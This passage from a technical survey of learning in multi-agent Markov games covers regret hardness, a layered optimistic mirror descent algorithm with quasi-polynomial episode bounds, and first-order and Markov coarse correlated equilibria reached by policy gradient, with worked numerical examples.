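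Players whose policies have memory might avoid the theorem by punishing anyone who deviates. Foster and colleagues rule this out for three players by adding an adviser, who names one of the other two players and an action. The adviser earns what that player would gain by switching to the action, and that player loses the same amount. The adviser can secure at least zero whatever the others do, so they can't deter it by punishment. This version of the theorem assumes that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve PPAD either. The two-player case with memory remained open, and a polynomial-time algorithm for repeated two-player games suggests it may be easier.

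With many players, finding such a sequence is hard even without a complexity assumption. If the m players don't know the game, any algorithm that finds one must make exponentially many queries in m to the game's rewards and transitions, unless the sequence itself is exponentially long. This holds even if computing time is unlimited and the numbers of states, actions and rounds are polynomial in m. In matrix games, by contrast, standard no-regret algorithms have regret bounds that don't depend on the number of players.

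### A quasi-polynomial algorithm

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues gave an independent algorithm with low regret against all deviations, including those with memory, in games where every player can affect the transitions. The algorithm needs exponentially many episodes in H, so it doesn't contradict the hardness theorem.

The algorithm is a layered form of optimistic mirror descent. For each state, a player keeps a reference strategy x̃. Before episode t, the player takes a step from x̃ using the action values from episode t−1 and plays the resulting strategy. After the episode, the player steps again from the same x̃ using the new action values and stores the result as the next x̃. Each step maximises the expected action value minus a penalty for moving away from x̃. The penalty comes from a smoothed entropy, so it stays bounded even when some actions have probability zero.

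The step size in round h is

η_h = η_0 T^(−α_h), with α_h = (3(H−h) + 1)/(3H + 1).

The case H = 2 shows why the exponents take this form. The step sizes are then proportional to T^(−4/7) in round 1 and T^(−1/7) in round 2. Up to constants, three terms dominate the regret:

- Learning in round 1 costs 1/η_1 = T^(4/7), because small steps take longer to reach a good policy.
- Changes in how often play reaches each state of round 2 cost Tη_1/η_2 = T^(4/7).
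- Changes in the action values cost Tη_2³ = T^(4/7). Optimism makes this cost depend on how much the values change rather than on how large they are.

Dividing by T gives an average regret of order T^(−3/7). In general, the rate is T^(−3/(3H+1)).

| Rounds H | Step size in round 1 | Step size in round H | Average regret | Episodes needed for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−4/7) | T^(−1/7) | T^(−3/7) | 215 times as many |
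| 10 | T^(−28/31) | T^(−1/31) | T^(−3/31) | 22 billion times as many |

For an error of ε, the policy in each round must change about ε times as fast as the policy in the next round. Each additional round multiplies the number of episodes by about 1/ε, so the total grows like (1/ε)^(H+1/3). The constants are also large. For two players with two actions each, H = 2, η_0 = 0.1 and costs between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.1 only after about 160 million episodes. With H = 10, the number rises to more than 10^56, whatever the value of η_0. In experiments on four small games, the error fell over a run of only 1,000 episodes.

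The theorem above assumes full feedback, meaning exact action values after every episode. Under partial feedback, players keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes and estimate the values from that block. They also give every action a minimum probability. Play must reach every state with probability at least κ > 0. These changes multiply the number of episodes needed by a polynomial factor.

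Discounting removes the exponential dependence on the horizon. The players run the algorithm on the first L rounds and play uniformly at random afterwards, with L large enough that the remaining rounds are worth at most ε/2. With γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.1, 16 rounds are enough, and halving ε adds two or three more. For a fixed γ, L grows like log(1/ε), so the number of episodes is at most

(a polynomial in the number of players, log A and log(1/ε), divided by ε)^(O(log(1/ε))).

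This bound is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, so it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The bound for partial feedback has the same form, with extra factors for estimation.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also adapt the hardness proof to discounted games. With a fixed γ, the matrix game can be repeated only about log n times, where n is its number of actions, because discounting makes later rounds count for too little. The aggregation argument then covers polynomially many policies only if the error in the matrix game is a constant. At a constant error, an algorithm that takes slightly more than polynomial time already exists, so the usual assumption about PPAD isn't enough. They instead assume the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, as Rubinstein did for two-player matrix games. Under this assumption, for every fixed rational γ and every polynomial limit on the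 number of policies in the mixture, there is a polynomially small error that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach.

The upper and lower bounds don't quite match. The lower bound rules out polynomial time, but an algorithm faster than the layered one may still exist, and Yorulmaz and colleagues leave the exact complexity open.

### First-order correlated equilibria

Plain gradient ascent does satisfy a weaker condition in every game with smooth payoffs. Ahunbay considers deviations in which players change their policies slightly along given directions f_i(π), after removing any part that would leave the policy set. A distribution σ over joint policies is an ε-approximate first-order correlated equilibrium for a family of such directions if

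E_{π∼σ} [ Σ_i f_i(π) · g_i(π) ] ≤ ε × (a factor for the size and smoothness of f and the payoffs)

for every f in the family. To first order, the players then gain nothing in total from a small step along f. The equilibrium is coarse if each f is the gradient of a single function h of the joint policy. A stationary version of the definition instead removes the outward part from the payoff gradients g_i, and requires the average to be close to zero rather than merely not positive.

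The coarse version suits gradient ascent because of a telescoping sum. Away from the edges of the policy set, one update by all players changes h by

h(π_{t+1}) − h(π_t) ≈ η Σ_i ∇_i h(π_t) · g_i(π_t).

Over the whole run, the left sides add up to the difference between the last and first values of h, which is bounded, so the average of the sum on the right tends to zero even if the policies cycle forever. Most of Ahunbay's proof deals with the edges. If all players use the same step sizes, proportional to 1/√t, the error falls like 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, for every h with a Lipschitz gradient.

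Ahunbay proves this for action sets that include the probability simplex. In a Markov game, the projected update applies to each state separately, so each player-state pair can be treated as a separate player whose strategy set is a simplex. The theorem therefore applies to independent policy gradient with exact gradients in every finite discounted Markov game.

Its implications depend on h. If h is player i's value V_i, the average improvement from the player's own steps must cancel the average drift caused by the other players. In a potential game, h can be the potential Φ. The average then becomes the mean squared length of the players' gradients after removing the outward part, so these gradients become small on average. By gradient domination, the Nash gap also becomes small on average.

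To compare play with a fixed alternative π_i′, let h be minus half the squared distance from π_i to π_i′. The condition then bounds the average of g_i(π) · (π_i′ − π_i). In a matrix game, this product is exactly the gain from switching to π_i′, so the condition implies an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. In a Markov game, the product is not the gain, because the gradient weights states by how often the current policies visit them, not by how often they would be visited after the switch.

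The two-state game of keeping and sending shows the difference. Suppose in 93% of episodes, player 2 always keeps and player 1 sends with probability 0.65. In the other 7%, player 2 always sends and player 1 always keeps.

| Player 1's gain from always sending | First-order estimate | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| When player 2 always keeps (93%) | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| When player 2 always sends (7%) | −6.13 | −3.50 |
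| Average | −0.05 | +0.03 |

Player 1's first-order gain from moving towards any fixed policy is negative, yet player 1 would have earned more by always sending. A different h can't simply correct the weights, because the correct weights depend on player 2's policy. An h that includes them also changes when player 2's policy changes, so the theorem then bounds only the sum of player 1's gain and a term from player 2's steps.

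### What policy gradient reaches in every Markov game

D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the learning path with a similar condition that applies to each state separately. Their Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over pairs of a state and a stationary joint policy. In the episodic version, chance draws the policy, then a state in proportion to how often that policy visits it. Each player sees the state but neither the policy nor its own recommended action. At equilibrium, no player can gain by choosing a fixed action at that moment if everyone follows the drawn policy from the next state onwards.

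By the gradient formula, this is the same as having no first-order regret towards any fixed action in any single state. A deviation lasts for only one action, so it doesn't change how often play visits the current state. The unknown weights therefore drop out, so players only need to evaluate the current joint policy correctly and have low regret in each state under the resulting values.

D'Andrea and Light prove that projected policy gradient with REINFORCE-style estimates does both in every finite discounted game. Each player sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. With suitable step sizes, the expected violation of the condition falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so reducing it tenfold takes at most about 1,000 times as many episodes. They prove a similar result for an actor-critic method that learns from one continuing run, in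 which players also see one another's actions.

An investment game from the paper shows how much weaker the condition is than Nash equilibrium. In a poor state, two players choose whether to invest, at a cost of ½ each, to raise the probability of moving to a rich state. With γ = 4/5, each wants to invest exactly when the other invests with probability below ½. The only stationary equilibria have exactly one player investing, or each investing with probability ½. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria lead to the same three pairs of investment probabilities.

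Suppose instead that play divides equally between two joint policies. Under the first, player 1 invests with probability 2/3 and player 2 never invests. Under the second, the roles are reversed. Neither joint policy is an equilibrium. Under the first, investing is worth 0.115 more to player 1 than not investing. Always investing would change its action a third of the time, for an average gain of 0.038. Under the second, always investing would lose it 0.038. The gain and loss cancel, and never investing would only lower player 1's payoff. The mixture therefore satisfies the condition, although both players could gain if they knew which policy was in use.

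The new condition reduces to an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium when there is one state. It becomes a Markov perfect equilibrium when the distribution contains a single product policy that visits every state. D'Andrea and Light also prove that for every distribution satisfying the condition, some learning algorithm with low regret in each state and accurate evaluation converges to that distribution. These two properties therefore can't guarantee anything stronger than the condition without further assumptions about the game or the algorithm.

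One such assumption is that no single player has much influence on the next state. In large routing games, for example, transitions depend on the players' combined behaviour, and each player's influence shrinks like 1/n as the number of players n grows. For a fixed discount factor, averaging the action distributions that arise during learning then gives an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, with a remaining error that also shrinks like 1/n.
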